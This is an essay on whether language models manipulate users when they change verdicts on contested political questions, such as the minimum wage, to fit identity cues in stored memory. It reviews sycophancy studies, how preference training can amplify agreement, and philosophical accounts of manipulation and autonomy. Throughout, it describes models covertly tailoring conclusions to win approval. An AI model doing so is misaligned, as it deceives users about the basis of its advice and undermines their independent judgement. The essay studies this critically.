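# Is It Manipulation When an AI Model Fits Its Opinions to Who It Thinks You Are?

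## Requested viewpoints and unrequested changes of opinion

People put political and moral questions to AI models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model often has some information about the user, whether from earlier in the conversation, a profile the user filled in, or a memory of past chats that the assistant's software adds before each new question. This information can change the answer, and sometimes it changes the opinion itself. Two people can ask the same question about taxes or immigration and get opposite verdicts, with no sign in either answer that the model could have given a different one. *Inferred opinion tailoring* means changing the conclusion on a contested question, without being asked, to fit what the model infers about the user's identity or views. Whether this is manipulation depends partly on what the models do and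 partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute.

Take a question about raising the minimum wage, the lowest hourly pay that the law allows. The users and answers below are invented.

- (a) A user about whom the model has no information asks, "Is raising the minimum wage a good idea?" The model goes through the evidence on pay and jobs and concludes that a moderate increase is, on balance, a good idea.
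- (b) A user types, "Give me the conservative case on raising the minimum wage." The model argues that an increase would cost low-skilled workers their jobs and squeeze small firms, and it ends on the verdict that the increase is a bad idea. The verdict belongs to the viewpoint that the user named.
- (c) A user's stored memory includes a subscription to a conservative magazine and some help with a speech to a local Republican club. The user asks only, "Is it a good idea?" The model concludes that the increase is a bad idea, for the same reasons about jobs and small firms, and the answer makes no mention of the memory.
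- (d) Memory, question and verdict are as in (c), but the answer opens with the sentence, "I have fitted this to the conservative views that your earlier chats suggest."

Case (b) is a *requested perspective*. Case (c) is inferred opinion tailoring. The magazine and the speech are *identity cues*, meaning anything in the conversation or stored memory that suggests who the user is or what the user believes. Case (d) adds *disclosure*, meaning the user learns that the model tailored the answer and on what basis. The body of the text could be identical in (b), (c) and (d).

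Researchers who test models make nearly the same distinction between a request and an inference. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes in language models, treats prompts of the form "You are a CFO" as a deliberate way of steering the output. It contrasts them with "I am a CFO", the kind of personal context that can reach a model through account settings or session memory without the user meaning to steer the output.

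### Tone and conclusion

Fitting an answer to its reader is mostly harmless, and people do it whenever they talk. A doctor describes a torn ligament differently to a colleague and to a ten-year-old, but tells both that the knee needs six weeks of rest. Listeners differ in what they already know, which words they understand and which comparisons mean anything to them, so a speaker who wants to get the same message across to everyone has to vary the wording. A model could likewise explain the minimum wage to a café owner using a weekly payroll and to a student using a first summer job, warmly to one and briskly to the other, and still reach the same *substantive conclusion*, which is what the answer presents as true, right or best.

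A model's emotional tone and its agreement with the user can change separately in practice. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared personalised and unpersonalised replies to open-ended requests for personal advice. Six of the nine models used significantly more emotionally validating language when they had information about the user, but their personalised replies were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

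Specialists generally consider it more sycophantic for a model to side with a user's position than to adapt to the user as a person. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 model behaviours from −3 (not sycophantic at all) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unspoken accommodation to the user as a person, which includes mirroring their communication style, averaged a near-neutral 0.14. Siding with the user's position averaged above 1, and the rating was almost the same whether the model did so openly or by selecting evidence and leaving out alternatives.

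An answer that spends four paragraphs on lost jobs and one clause on higher pay conveys a verdict even if it declines to state one. Examples are a matter of manner only if they illustrate a conclusion that would stand without them. But if the café owner asks whether the wage increase would be good for the café, the café is part of the question, and an answer that ignored it would be worse.

### Removing the cue

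A single answer can't show whether the model tailored it to the user. The user in case (c) sees a competent argument against raising the minimum wage, one that a conservative economist might write for anybody. Tailoring can be tested by removing the identity cue, asking the same question again and seeing whether the conclusion changes. The *counterfactual answer* is the one the model would have given without the cue. If it is "good idea" where the user got "bad idea", the cue made the difference. Models generate text with some randomness, so one repetition proves little. A proper test requires asking many times with and without the cue and comparing how often each verdict comes up.

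Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used this design on five assistants. They asked for comments on a written argument, then asked again with "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument" added to the prompt. The feedback became more positive or more negative to match, although the argument was the same. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), an identity label alone, with no stated opinion, was enough to shift the political stance of all 13 models tested.

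Adding any text to a prompt can affect the output, so a careful test also needs controls. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question. Its controls were a profile of somebody else and a long run of unrelated science and maths questions. The matching profile raised unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, while the wrong profile changed it little and the unrelated questions lowered it slightly. The increase therefore came from the profile's content rather than from the presence of extra text.

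The test can detect whether a model's opinion changes with cues about the user, but it doesn't show that the cue-free answer is correct. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) tested six commercial models on 418 statements from a German voting-advice tool and found that, with no information about the user, all six leaned towards left-wing and green parties. Those models are old now, but a conservative could still fairly reply that the answer in case (a) has a slant of its own.

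The test also can't be used to distinguish a request from an inference. Batzner and colleagues reran their statements with a politician's name and details, first after "I am" and then after "You are". They expected the role-play instruction to change the answers more than the self-introduction did, but found no notable difference. Since a request and a self-description can change the text equally, case (b) differs from case (c) in what the user asked for, which can't be determined from the text.

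### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers sort influences by how they work on a person. Rational persuasion offers reasons that the listener can weigh and reject. Coercion works by threat, and its victim usually sees what is going on but has no acceptable alternative. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) places manipulation in the grey area between them. Case (c) resembles persuasion because it contains reasons, perhaps good ones, and no threat, but the model reached its verdict because of who was reading. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which would make case (c) a clear instance. The Cardiff essay adds that an influence can be non-accidental without anybody intending it, which is relevant to machines. A video site's recommender system optimises for engagement, and that explains what viewers see,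 whether or not any designer had a particular viewer in mind.

### How training can reward agreement

*Preference-based training* can lead a model to give conservatives conservative conclusions without anyone at an AI company deciding that it should. It means training a model towards the answers that human raters, or models of them, prefer. Developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how much raters will like an answer. They then adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model can reflect that preference and the adjustment can strengthen it.

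Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference-based training.) Suppose that beforehand a share $p$ of the model's answers to some prompt agree with the user's stance. In the idealised version of the training, each answer's probability gets multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Write $m_1$ for the average weight of the agreeing answers and $m_0$ for the average weight of the rest. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

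$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ matters for questions of opinion because it is largest when the model's answers are evenly split. To use invented numbers, if agreeing answers carry one and a half times the weight of the others, a model that agreed in half of its answers will now agree in 60 percent of them, whereas a model that agreed in 1 percent will move only to about 1.5 percent. A capable model gives nearly the same answer to a simple sum every time, but its answers on the minimum wage may well favor either side, so a small bias can change them far more. Shapira and colleagues apply the result to users with false beliefs, though the algebra holds for any stance.

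In their account, the bias favours whatever stance the prompt signals, so the same reward model can score a conservative answer higher for a conservative and a progressive answer higher for a progressive. Covering both sides of an issue in the training data does not by itself remove this bias. When Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models, agreement scored higher than correction, on average, for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. All the prompts tested contained a factual mistake or a mistaken challenge from the user, so the figure does not apply directly to political opinion.

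How strongly raters favour agreement is less clear than it once looked. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred in a set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined Anthropic's comparisons and two other sets, and distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of about 11 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a set with annotators from five countries, the gap was 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right.

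This weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter, though it does so least for contested moral questions, where the gap was 14.7 points in Anthropic's data and 19.6 in Chatbot Arena, a site whose visitors vote on answers. On contested factual claims, the gap was close to the average for each dataset. The minimum wage is partly a moral question and partly a factual one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that sycophancy can arise without human raters. Developers can have one model grade another's answers against a written guide. When the team asked Claude Opus to write such a guide for the value "supportiveness", without mentioning sycophancy, the guide rewarded answers that "validate their views". The team then trained a small Llama model on guides for twenty values, chosen because they seemed likely to have this effect. Unwarranted agreement was about three percentage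 points higher than after training on guides for the opposite values. The effect is small and was measured in one small model, but it is fairly clear how asking for kindness can also produce some deference.

### Sycophancy or steerability

Most of this research uses the term *sycophancy*, meaning a model's tendency to sacrifice accuracy or independent judgement in order to agree with or flatter users. Beyond clear cases, such as a model that abandons a correct answer because the user pushed back, researchers disagree on where helpful adaptation becomes sycophancy. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 94.3 percent of the experts called sycophancy a significant problem, but one expert's rating of a given behaviour poorly predicted another's. Ye and colleagues also compare two benchmarks that give opposite results for Google's Gemini, which ranks as the most sycophantic model when the benchmark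 measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals and as the least when it measures social validation.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, try to separate sycophancy from helpfulness with three conditions: the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or due correction. Warmth alone does not qualify, and a factual error is not required. They check the last condition by asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective advisor would have said something materially different.

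That works well for an arithmetic mistake but less well for the minimum wage, where two honest advisors might differ. A standard in OpenAI's published rules for its models, in the February 2025 version that Ye and colleagues quote, avoids this difficulty: the assistant "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". We can apply that rule to case (c) without knowing the right minimum wage, because we know that the same model gave a stranger the opposite verdict and that only the user's apparent politics explains the change.

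Other researchers would drop the word "sycophancy" because it suggests a motive to flatter, and prompt experiments measure neither motive nor how people perceive the flattery. Batzner and colleagues therefore described their German results as "personalization". In a later review, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues found no study in their sample that measured how people perceive sycophantic behaviour, and they recommended "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for work that leaves perception out. "Steerability" is another neutral term. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes its use in related work such as STEER-BENCH, which tests whether people can deliberately steer models towards the norms of contrasting communities.

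"Steerability" suits case (b), where the user chooses to steer the model. It suits case (c) badly, because it wrongly implies that a user who once mentioned a magazine subscription made the same choice.

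## The view that manipulation is hidden influence

On one influential view, a model manipulates a user when it influences the user's thinking in a way the user can't see. This view comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), whose *Online Manipulation* defines manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". They had in mind targeted advertising, Uber's messages to its drivers, and the voter profiles that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica built from Facebook data, but their definition is general enough to cover chatbots.

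They distinguish kinds of influence using the example of a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. She can persuade them, by arguing that late hours in summer will bring in more commission or by offering overtime pay, or she can coerce them by threatening their jobs. Either way the staff know what she is doing, and even under threat they make the decision themselves. But if she is bluffing and has no power to fire anybody, they decide based on a false picture of their options, and she has manipulated them. People can also exert hidden influence without saying anything false, for instance by slipping in a mention of something the other person feels guilty about.

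Many philosophers tie manipulation to irrationality. Susser and colleagues tie it to whether the person is aware of the influence, so someone can be manipulated and still decide rationally. Two of their examples concern a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends parade martinis in front of the drinker, who gives in. Susser and colleagues argue that this isn't manipulation, because the drinker knew about the pressure and could weigh it or resist it. In the second, friends who know that the drinker worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them. The drinker reads the articles and stays sober, unaware of the plan. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though the drinker would agree that staying sober was the better decision.

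The second story is closer to case (c), where the model told a conservative user that raising the minimum wage was a bad idea. The reasons it gave about jobs and small firms may be good, but on this account it could still have manipulated the user.

### Covert, targeted and exploiting a vulnerability

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation more fully, as influencing people's decisions covertly and on purpose by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities.

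An influence is covert if the person isn't consciously aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware of [it] were they to try and understand" what was affecting the decision. Uber's app, for example, lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. This pressures drivers to keep going, but Susser and colleagues don't class it as clearly manipulative, because drivers probably understand what the app is doing. They do call Uber's maps of passenger demand manipulative, because the maps mixed live figures with predictions and so misled drivers about where the better-paid rides were.

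Targeting means using something about the particular person. A doctor's banner advertisement on a health website is unlikely to manipulate anyone. Susser and colleagues would object if the doctor were a psychiatrist and the advertisement went only to people who seemed depressed, at the hours when they probably felt worst. Some vulnerabilities are common to nearly everyone, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, while others belong to one person, such as a particular fear or a bill about to fall due.

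The longer paper makes hiddenness the only strictly necessary condition. Hidden influence usually works through targeting and exploitation, and closer targeting makes a practice more worrying, but an untargeted influence can still be manipulation if it is hidden.

Applied to case (c), the argument runs as follows.

1. The user's stored memory changed the model's verdict. Without it, the model would have called the increase a good idea.
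2. The verdict affects how the user makes up their mind about the minimum wage.
3. The user doesn't know that the memory changed the verdict, and couldn't easily find out by trying to understand what was influencing them.
4. The verdict works on the user through a vulnerability, and the memory fits it to this particular user.
5. Influencing people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities, is manipulation.
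6. So case (c) is manipulation.

The example stipulates Step 1, but it would need testing with a real assistant. Step 2 can hold even if the answer doesn't change how the person votes. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation has to affect the target, but that it can interfere with how a person reaches a decision without altering the decision. On their view, a lifelong opponent of minimum wages who would probably have voted the same way after any answer could still have been manipulated. Step 5 is the definition itself, which critics reject because guilt trips seem manipulative and are often obvious. The definition also requires somebody to intend the influence to be hidden, and a language model may not have such an intention.

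Choosing what somebody reads can be a hidden influence even when they can see everything they read. The drinker could read the articles about calories in full but didn't know why those articles had appeared. So a defender of the model who objects to step 3 can't show that nothing is hidden just by pointing out that the user can read every word of the argument about jobs.

### What the user doesn't know

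Calling the influence in case (c) "hidden" runs together four facts that the user lacks:

- *The tailoring.* The verdict depended on who was asking.
- *The cue.* The magazine subscription and the speech made the difference, and not, say, the user's home town.
- *The counterfactual answer.* A stranger who asked the same question would have read that the increase was a good idea.
- *The basis of the verdict.* The model arrived at "bad idea" because that conclusion was likely to win this user's approval, and not because the evidence favoured it.

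A user could know some of these facts and not others. Someone who has read about personalised chatbots may suspect tailoring without being able to name the cue. Another user may compare answers with a neighbour and put the difference down to chance.

Susser and colleagues' reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein helps show which of the four has to be hidden. Sunstein agrees that manipulation is usually hidden but thinks hiddenness is too hard to define to serve as the test. If a government puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them effective, or else be guilty of manipulation? Susser and colleagues reply that people get through life on "reliable assumptions". Nobody can trace every influence on a decision, but the average smoker roughly understands that health officials are using facts and disgust to get people to smoke less. Suppose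 it came out that the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings to move people from smoking to drinking. The pictures would be the same, but the smoker's assumption would be false, and the public could rightly feel manipulated.

The cue in case (c) is like the psychology of the warnings. A user who knew that the model fits its verdicts to its readers' politics would understand the influence well enough without knowing which item in the memory revealed their politics. The counterfactual answer, the one a stranger got, is the best evidence of tailoring, but a user who never saw it could still understand that the verdict was made to suit them.

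The basis of the verdict corresponds to the alcohol industry's payment, and it is what must be hidden for the answer to count as manipulation on this account. The user wrongly takes the answer to be the model's assessment of the evidence. The basis is usually hidden by hiding the tailoring, since users who don't know that the answer depended on them can hardly know how it did. But users can know about the tailoring and still be wrong about the basis. If a café owner is told only that the answer "takes your profile into account", they might reasonably but wrongly suppose that the model had considered what higher wages would do to a café.

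The basis is also the hardest of the four facts to establish. Preference-based training can reward agreement, but a model might instead reach conservative verdicts after conservative cues because the two often occur together in the text it learned from. The verdict would then follow the user's apparent politics rather than their likely approval. The account can allow for this, because the user's assumption is false in either case.

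### Trust and the liking for confirmation

One plausible candidate for the vulnerability in step 4 is that people like having their views confirmed. They may read an agreeable answer less critically than a disagreeable one, and the stored memory indicates which answer this user will find agreeable. The other is the user's trust that the adviser's opinion is independent of their own.

Susser and colleagues use the word "vulnerability" broadly. They count the lack of perfect information as a vulnerability that every lie exploits, even though there is nothing irrational about lacking information. Trusting advisers is also reasonable, since nobody could check everything alone, but it can be a vulnerability in the same sense because it leaves a person open to an adviser who doesn't deserve that trust.

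Trust also explains more of what goes wrong in case (c). People ask for a second opinion because agreement from somebody who might have disagreed is evidence. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the minimum wage question has a right answer, and that the user is 60 percent confident that the increase is a bad idea. Suppose also that an independent adviser gets such questions right 70 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct. If this adviser agrees, the user's confidence should rise to

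$$\frac{0.6\times 0.7}{0.6\times 0.7+0.4\times 0.3}\approx 0.78.$$

If an adviser would have said "bad idea" to this user whatever the truth was, the agreement is no evidence, and the user's confidence should stay at 60 percent. A user who can't tell which kind of adviser they have may end up 18 points more confident than they should be. These numbers are invented and cover only the bare verdict. The adviser's arguments can still be worth something. Even users who would rather be challenged can become overconfident this way, though users who like agreement may be less inclined to check.

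But trust alone makes the influence no more personal than a newspaper's influence on its readers. The memory makes it personal, because it determines which verdict the user ends up trusting. This fits the description of targeting, provided that "exploiting" a weakness doesn't require someone who means to profit from it. A reader who thinks it does can reject step 4. The argument would then have to rest on hiddenness alone, which the longer paper allows, but that exposes it to a more serious objection.

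### Most of what shapes an answer is out of sight

Someone who asks a model about the minimum wage sees almost nothing of what produced the answer. The training text, the raters' preferences, the developer's standing instructions and the randomness in the wording are all hidden, and they affect the stranger in case (a) as much as the conservative in case (c). If hidden influence were enough for manipulation, practically every answer from every model would be manipulation, and the word would no longer identify anything special about case (c).

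Klenk points out in a footnote to *(Online) Manipulation* that covertness isn't sufficient for manipulation. A patient may be unaware of the nurse who assists at their operation, but the nurse isn't hiding and isn't manipulating anyone. Klenk reads defenders of the hidden-influence view as claiming only that covertness is necessary. On that reading, the nurse isn't a counterexample to their view, but the argument about case (c) is incomplete, because something besides covertness has to make the tailoring manipulation.

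The reply about reliable assumptions can supply what is missing. People who use a language model know, at least vaguely, that it learned from a great deal of text and that a company trained it. The stranger in case (a) can't inspect that training but needn't be badly wrong about what kind of thing the answer is. In case (c) the user is wrong about this, because the answer looks like an assessment of a policy but depends on a fact about the user. But if the company had secretly instructed its model to oppose minimum wages for everybody, the stranger's assumptions in case (a) would be false too. The answer would then count as manipulation on this account even though it wasn't personalised, which seems right.

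Another repair is to ask whether the influence depends on going unnoticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes a formula from the philosopher Alan Strudler, on which manipulation changes behaviour through a chain of events that has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". By this test the nurse isn't manipulating the patient, since the operation would go just as well if the patient knew. In case (c), if the user learned that the model had said "bad idea" because of a magazine subscription, the verdict would lose its value as a second opinion, but the arguments about jobs would be as strong as before. On Strudler's formula, then, the model may manipulate the user through its verdict but not through its arguments.

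Some hidden influence on a model's answer is inevitable, but that doesn't excuse every hidden influence. One might argue that because something has to shape the answer, no single unseen factor is worse than another. People often defend "nudges" the same way. These are small changes to how people meet their options, such as putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this reasoning to a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to push a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The comparison supports the hidden-influence account only up to a point, because the man pushes his rival deliberately.

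The reply about reliable assumptions has its own problem. It makes hiddenness depend on what people take for granted, which can change. If everybody came to expect assistants to agree with them, nobody would be assuming anything false, and case (c) would stop being manipulation with no change in how the model works. Perhaps that is correct. Nobody feels manipulated by a shop assistant who says that the coat suits them. But a company could then stop its tailoring from counting as manipulation by doing it so openly and so often that users gave up hoping for an independent answer, which would hardly be respectful. A defender could say that people are *entitled* to make some assumptions, whatever they have learned to expect. Susser and colleagues lean this way when they write that people ought to be able to assume that nobody is secretly meddling in their decisions. The account then relies on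 a norm about what advisers owe the people who ask them, as well as on hiddenness.

### Opening a fresh chat

The model's defender can also appeal to the definition of "covert". An influence is hidden only if the user couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. The user in case (c) can open a new chat, ask the question again and compare the answers. If that takes only a minute, step 3 looks false.

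A new chat doesn't necessarily remove the cue, however, because the stored memory can carry over into it. The user would have to know about the memory and switch it off, and even then a single comparison would show little. Suppose the model's answer is "bad idea" 80 percent of the time with the memory and 30 percent of the time without it. A user who asks once each way will see "bad idea" with the memory and "good idea" without it only 56 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.7). If the memory had no effect and the answer was "bad idea" half the time either way, the user would see the same pair of answers 25 percent of the time. To have a good chance of detecting even this large a difference by ordinary statistical standards, the user would need to ask about fifteen to twenty times with the memory and as many times without it.

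Users will also think of comparing chats only if they already suspect that the answer depended on them. If they wonder why they now oppose the increase, they will naturally look at the arguments, and perhaps at their own prejudices. The longer paper covers this situation, since it also counts an influence as hidden if it thwarts people's capacity to become aware of it "by undermining usually reliable assumptions". One of its examples is native advertising, which imitates the articles or posts around it. Readers can often spot such an advertisement if they look for it, but Susser and colleagues still regard the practice as manipulative because spotting it takes "special vigilance". By that standard, being able to run an experiment doesn't make case (c) open.

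The objection succeeds for some users. A software developer who knows about the memory, has seen models change their answers and routinely asks important questions with the memory off could easily become aware of the tailoring. On this account, the same answer, produced in the same way, might manipulate a trusting user but not the developer. Susser and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they suggest that manipulation may come in degrees, depending on how well people understand the influences on them. A company could also make the influence less hidden without changing the answer, for example by adding a button that shows several replies generated without the memory. It is an empirical question how many users are in the developer's position and how many would press the button.

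### The harm to autonomy

If case (c) is manipulation, we still need to explain what is bad about it, particularly for a user who got sound arguments and a conclusion they like. Susser and colleagues say the harm is a loss of *autonomy*, which they describe as the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. An autonomous person can think a choice through, act on the result, and, on reflection, endorse their aims and reasons as their own. The standard is meant to be modest. People don't have to examine every choice, as long as they could roughly explain their reasons if asked.

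Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation can damage autonomy in two ways. It can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, as when an advertiser uses a countdown clock to rush a shopper into buying something the shopper would not have wanted after a night's sleep. It can also lead people to act for reasons that are "not authentically their own", even when they get what they wanted. Susser and colleagues illustrate the second harm with someone who has struggled all their life with a bad habit and wakes up one day to find it gone. The person would be glad, but also confused and a little suspicious, because they couldn't explain the change. So well-meant manipulation does harm too, though a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, may outweigh the harm.

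The first harm is hard to find in case (c). The user has conservative leanings and comes away with a conservative conclusion, so the model hasn't obviously steered them anywhere they wouldn't choose to go. The harm would be easier to find if the memory were misleading, for example if the user had helped with the Republican club's speech as a favour to a cousin, or was a conservative who had begun to doubt the party's position on wages and wanted an outside opinion. But in every version the model frustrates one of the user's ends, which is to find out whether the increase is a good idea.

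The second harm fits this view better, though not perfectly. The conservative user opposes the increase for real reasons that they understand and can state, namely that it would cost jobs and hurt small firms. But if asked how they became so confident, they might add that they had checked with an assistant that had no stake in the matter, and they would be wrong about that. They are a little like the person whose habit vanished, except that they have an explanation and don't know it is mistaken.

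Critics doubt that manipulation and loss of autonomy are so closely connected. In *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) accept that online technologies influence people and grant, for the sake of argument, that this influence is manipulative. But they deny that loss of autonomy follows. They read Susser and colleagues as claiming that manipulation necessarily involves a loss of autonomy, as being a bachelor necessarily involves being unmarried. They argue that the two are at most commonly connected, as bottles are commonly made of plastic.

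Part of their evidence for this reading is weak. They write that Susser and colleagues define manipulation as covert influence that stops people from slowing down and reflecting. Susser and colleagues mention slowing down and reflecting in a discussion of nudges, as something nutrition labels encourage people to do, and not in their definition. The reading is still fair, because they do say that manipulation always carries a harm and that the fundamental harm is to autonomy.

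Klenk and Hancock offer a counterexample, an imaginary app called Breakthrough that helps people free themselves from convention. It reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped those goals and prompts them to reconsider. An enthusiastic user named Cordula drops several old friends, whose company had come to seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon. She has thought about these changes and endorses them. She is autonomous by two standard philosophical tests, because she can revise her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and she responds to a wide range of reasons for and against what she does. Yet the app seems to have too much power over her, and Klenk and Hancock conclude that it manipulates her without reducing her autonomy.

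This isn't a strong case against the hidden-influence account. Cordula chose the app for its stated purpose, and most of its methods are visible. If she knows how it works, Susser and colleagues can say that it doesn't manipulate her, even if she is unwise to rely on it. If the algorithm is secretly steering her towards triathlons, she is wrong about her own reasons in the way that concerns them.

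The more general argument in Klenk and Hancock is harder to answer. Whenever somebody endorses an action on reflection, we can ask where the endorsement came from, whether its grounds were really theirs, and where those grounds came from. Manipulation could enter at any of these steps. If a theory required every step to be free of manipulation, hardly anybody could be sure that their decisions were autonomous, so any workable theory has to accept some decisions as autonomous despite manipulation further back. The decision in case (c) may well be one of them. The user endorses the verdict because of the evidence on jobs, and knows that evidence because the assistant presented it. The assistant presented it because of a magazine. If the user then thinks hard about the evidence and still agrees with it, the decision to oppose the increase looks autonomous by ordinary standards.

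The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different reason for caution: manipulation can sometimes support a person's autonomy. In its example, a woman has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner, and when she wavers, a friend manipulates her into sticking to that decision. Helping her honestly would still have been better, so something seems wrong with the manipulation even though it served her own choice. A defender of the autonomy view can reply that the friend briefly reduced her autonomy but increased it over time.

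Klenk and Hancock want researchers to investigate what leads people to feel that a technology has compromised their autonomy, rather than infer a loss of autonomy from the definition of manipulation. That seems sensible for case (c), since a single tailored answer about the minimum wage probably leaves most people as able to run their own lives as before. A smaller complaint applies whatever such research finds. The user wanted to know whether the increase was a good idea and thought the reply assessed that question, but the verdict depended on the user's own politics.

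## What a user's request changes morally

The user in case (b) authorised the slant by typing "Give me the conservative case", so they can't complain of being misled, even if the answer matches the one in case (c) word for word. Someone preparing for a debate or trying to understand a relative wants one side's arguments, and a balanced essay would be less useful to them.

The user in case (b) also knows whose viewpoint the answer expresses. When they read that the increase would put low-skilled workers out of work, they take it as part of a conservative argument and can ask what the other side would reply. In case (c), the same sentence looks like the result of weighing both sides.

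A user's request also changes what the answer means. In case (c), "the increase is a bad idea" is a verdict on the increase, but in case (b) the same words only describe how a conservative would argue, so the two answers can be wrong in different ways. If new research showed that the increase would do no harm, the verdict in case (c) would be mistaken, but the answer in case (b) could still accurately describe what conservatives argue. The answer in case (b) would be bad if it gave an argument that hardly any conservative accepts, even if that argument were correct.

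A measure of agreement alone can't capture what a user's request changes morally. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) defines "perspective sycophancy" as behaviour that excessively mirrors a user's viewpoint. Its participants rated, on a four-point scale, how closely a model's explanations of ten American political topics reflected their own views. A conservative who had asked for the conservative case might well give the top rating, even though the mirroring would not be excessive.

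The user in case (b) authorised a one-sided selection of the evidence, but not invented evidence. If the answer cites a study of job losses that doesn't exist, it deceives the user, who will take the study to be real, even if a conservative might have cited it. Similarly, jurors expect a defence lawyer to argue only for the defendant, but a lawyer who forges a receipt still deceives them.

A request to argue one side also stops applying once the user sincerely asks what to do. Suppose the user reads the conservative case, asks a few questions about inflation and then writes, "So should we raise it?" If the model keeps arguing as a conservative, it is still playing a role instead of giving its own view.

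Sometimes it isn't clear whether the user has requested a particular viewpoint. "As a conservative, what should I think of the increase?" could be a request for conservative reasoning, or the user could be introducing themselves before asking for an honest opinion. Loaded wording is a weaker sign of a request. *Framing the Narrative* tests contested terminology and politically slanted premises alongside information about the user, because all three can indicate a political leaning. But a user who writes "this job-killing wage mandate" has only given the model a cue and hasn't asked for a viewpoint.

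The request also has to come from the user. Companies that build products on language models can give the models a standing role, and *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* found that assigned roles substantially changed the models' political stance. If a magazine instructs its chatbot to answer as a conservative columnist, its readers haven't requested that viewpoint. Case (b) applies to them only if the magazine makes clear that the chatbot is playing that role.

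### Arguing from somebody else's premises

People often argue from beliefs they don't hold, and the political philosopher John Rawls described how to do it honestly. His *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) is about public reason, the requirement that the rules of our common life be justifiable to everyone they claim authority over (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Reason*). Citizens who follow it defend laws with reasons that people of other faiths, or of none, could reasonably accept. For people who think their religion conflicts with liberal democracy, Rawls describes a further kind of argument, "reasoning from conjecture". The speaker starts from what they believe are the listener's basic doctrines and tries to show that these support democracy after all. For example, an atheist might suggest to a believer that the rights of other faiths are among "the limits God sets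 to our liberty".

Rawls adds that conjecture must be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker must say openly what they are trying to do and that they don't assert the premises. This condition usefully describes how to argue openly from premises one doesn't hold. But Rawls didn't mean public reason to govern every conversation, and he exempts the media from it, so a chatbot that fails to meet the condition isn't breaking a rule he set.

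Wong (2018), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, treats such arguments as conditional. A politician who reasons with Muslims this way means "if I were a Muslim, then I would endorse a certain law", and neither affirms nor denies Islam. Wong sees nothing dishonest in having a firm opinion beforehand, as long as the speaker doesn't conceal it. He gives the example of the American senator Bernie Sanders, whom he describes as a secularised Jew, speaking at the evangelical Liberty University in 2015. Sanders quoted the Bible to argue that Christians should find vast inequality intolerable, and told his audience that he was not a theologian or an expert on the Bible.

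Case (b) has the same conditional form. The user supplies the premises, and the model works out what follows from them. In case (c), the model reasons from conservative premises without saying that its conclusion depends on them.

Conjecture gives only limited support to tailoring, because Rawls's account allows a speaker to adapt the reasons openly but offers no defence for adapting the conclusion. Sanders borrowed his audience's premises to argue for a conclusion he already held. A model could do the same by telling the conservative user that a moderate increase is, on balance, a good idea, and adding that it might appeal to conservatives because better-paid workers depend less on state benefits. In case (c), the model instead changes the verdict itself to suit the user. It also adapts the conclusion in case (b), but this is acceptable because the user asked for it and nobody takes it for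 the model's own.

Rawls's condition also assumes that the speaker has beliefs to disclose, and it is disputed whether language models have any. This matters less than it might, because the model in case (c) could still report that, without the memory, it would have called the increase a good idea.

Rawls, however, doesn't require a speaker who uses conjecture to wait for a request, though he does ask them to be open about the premises. This suggests that openness can sometimes make it honest to argue from someone else's viewpoint without the listener's prior consent.

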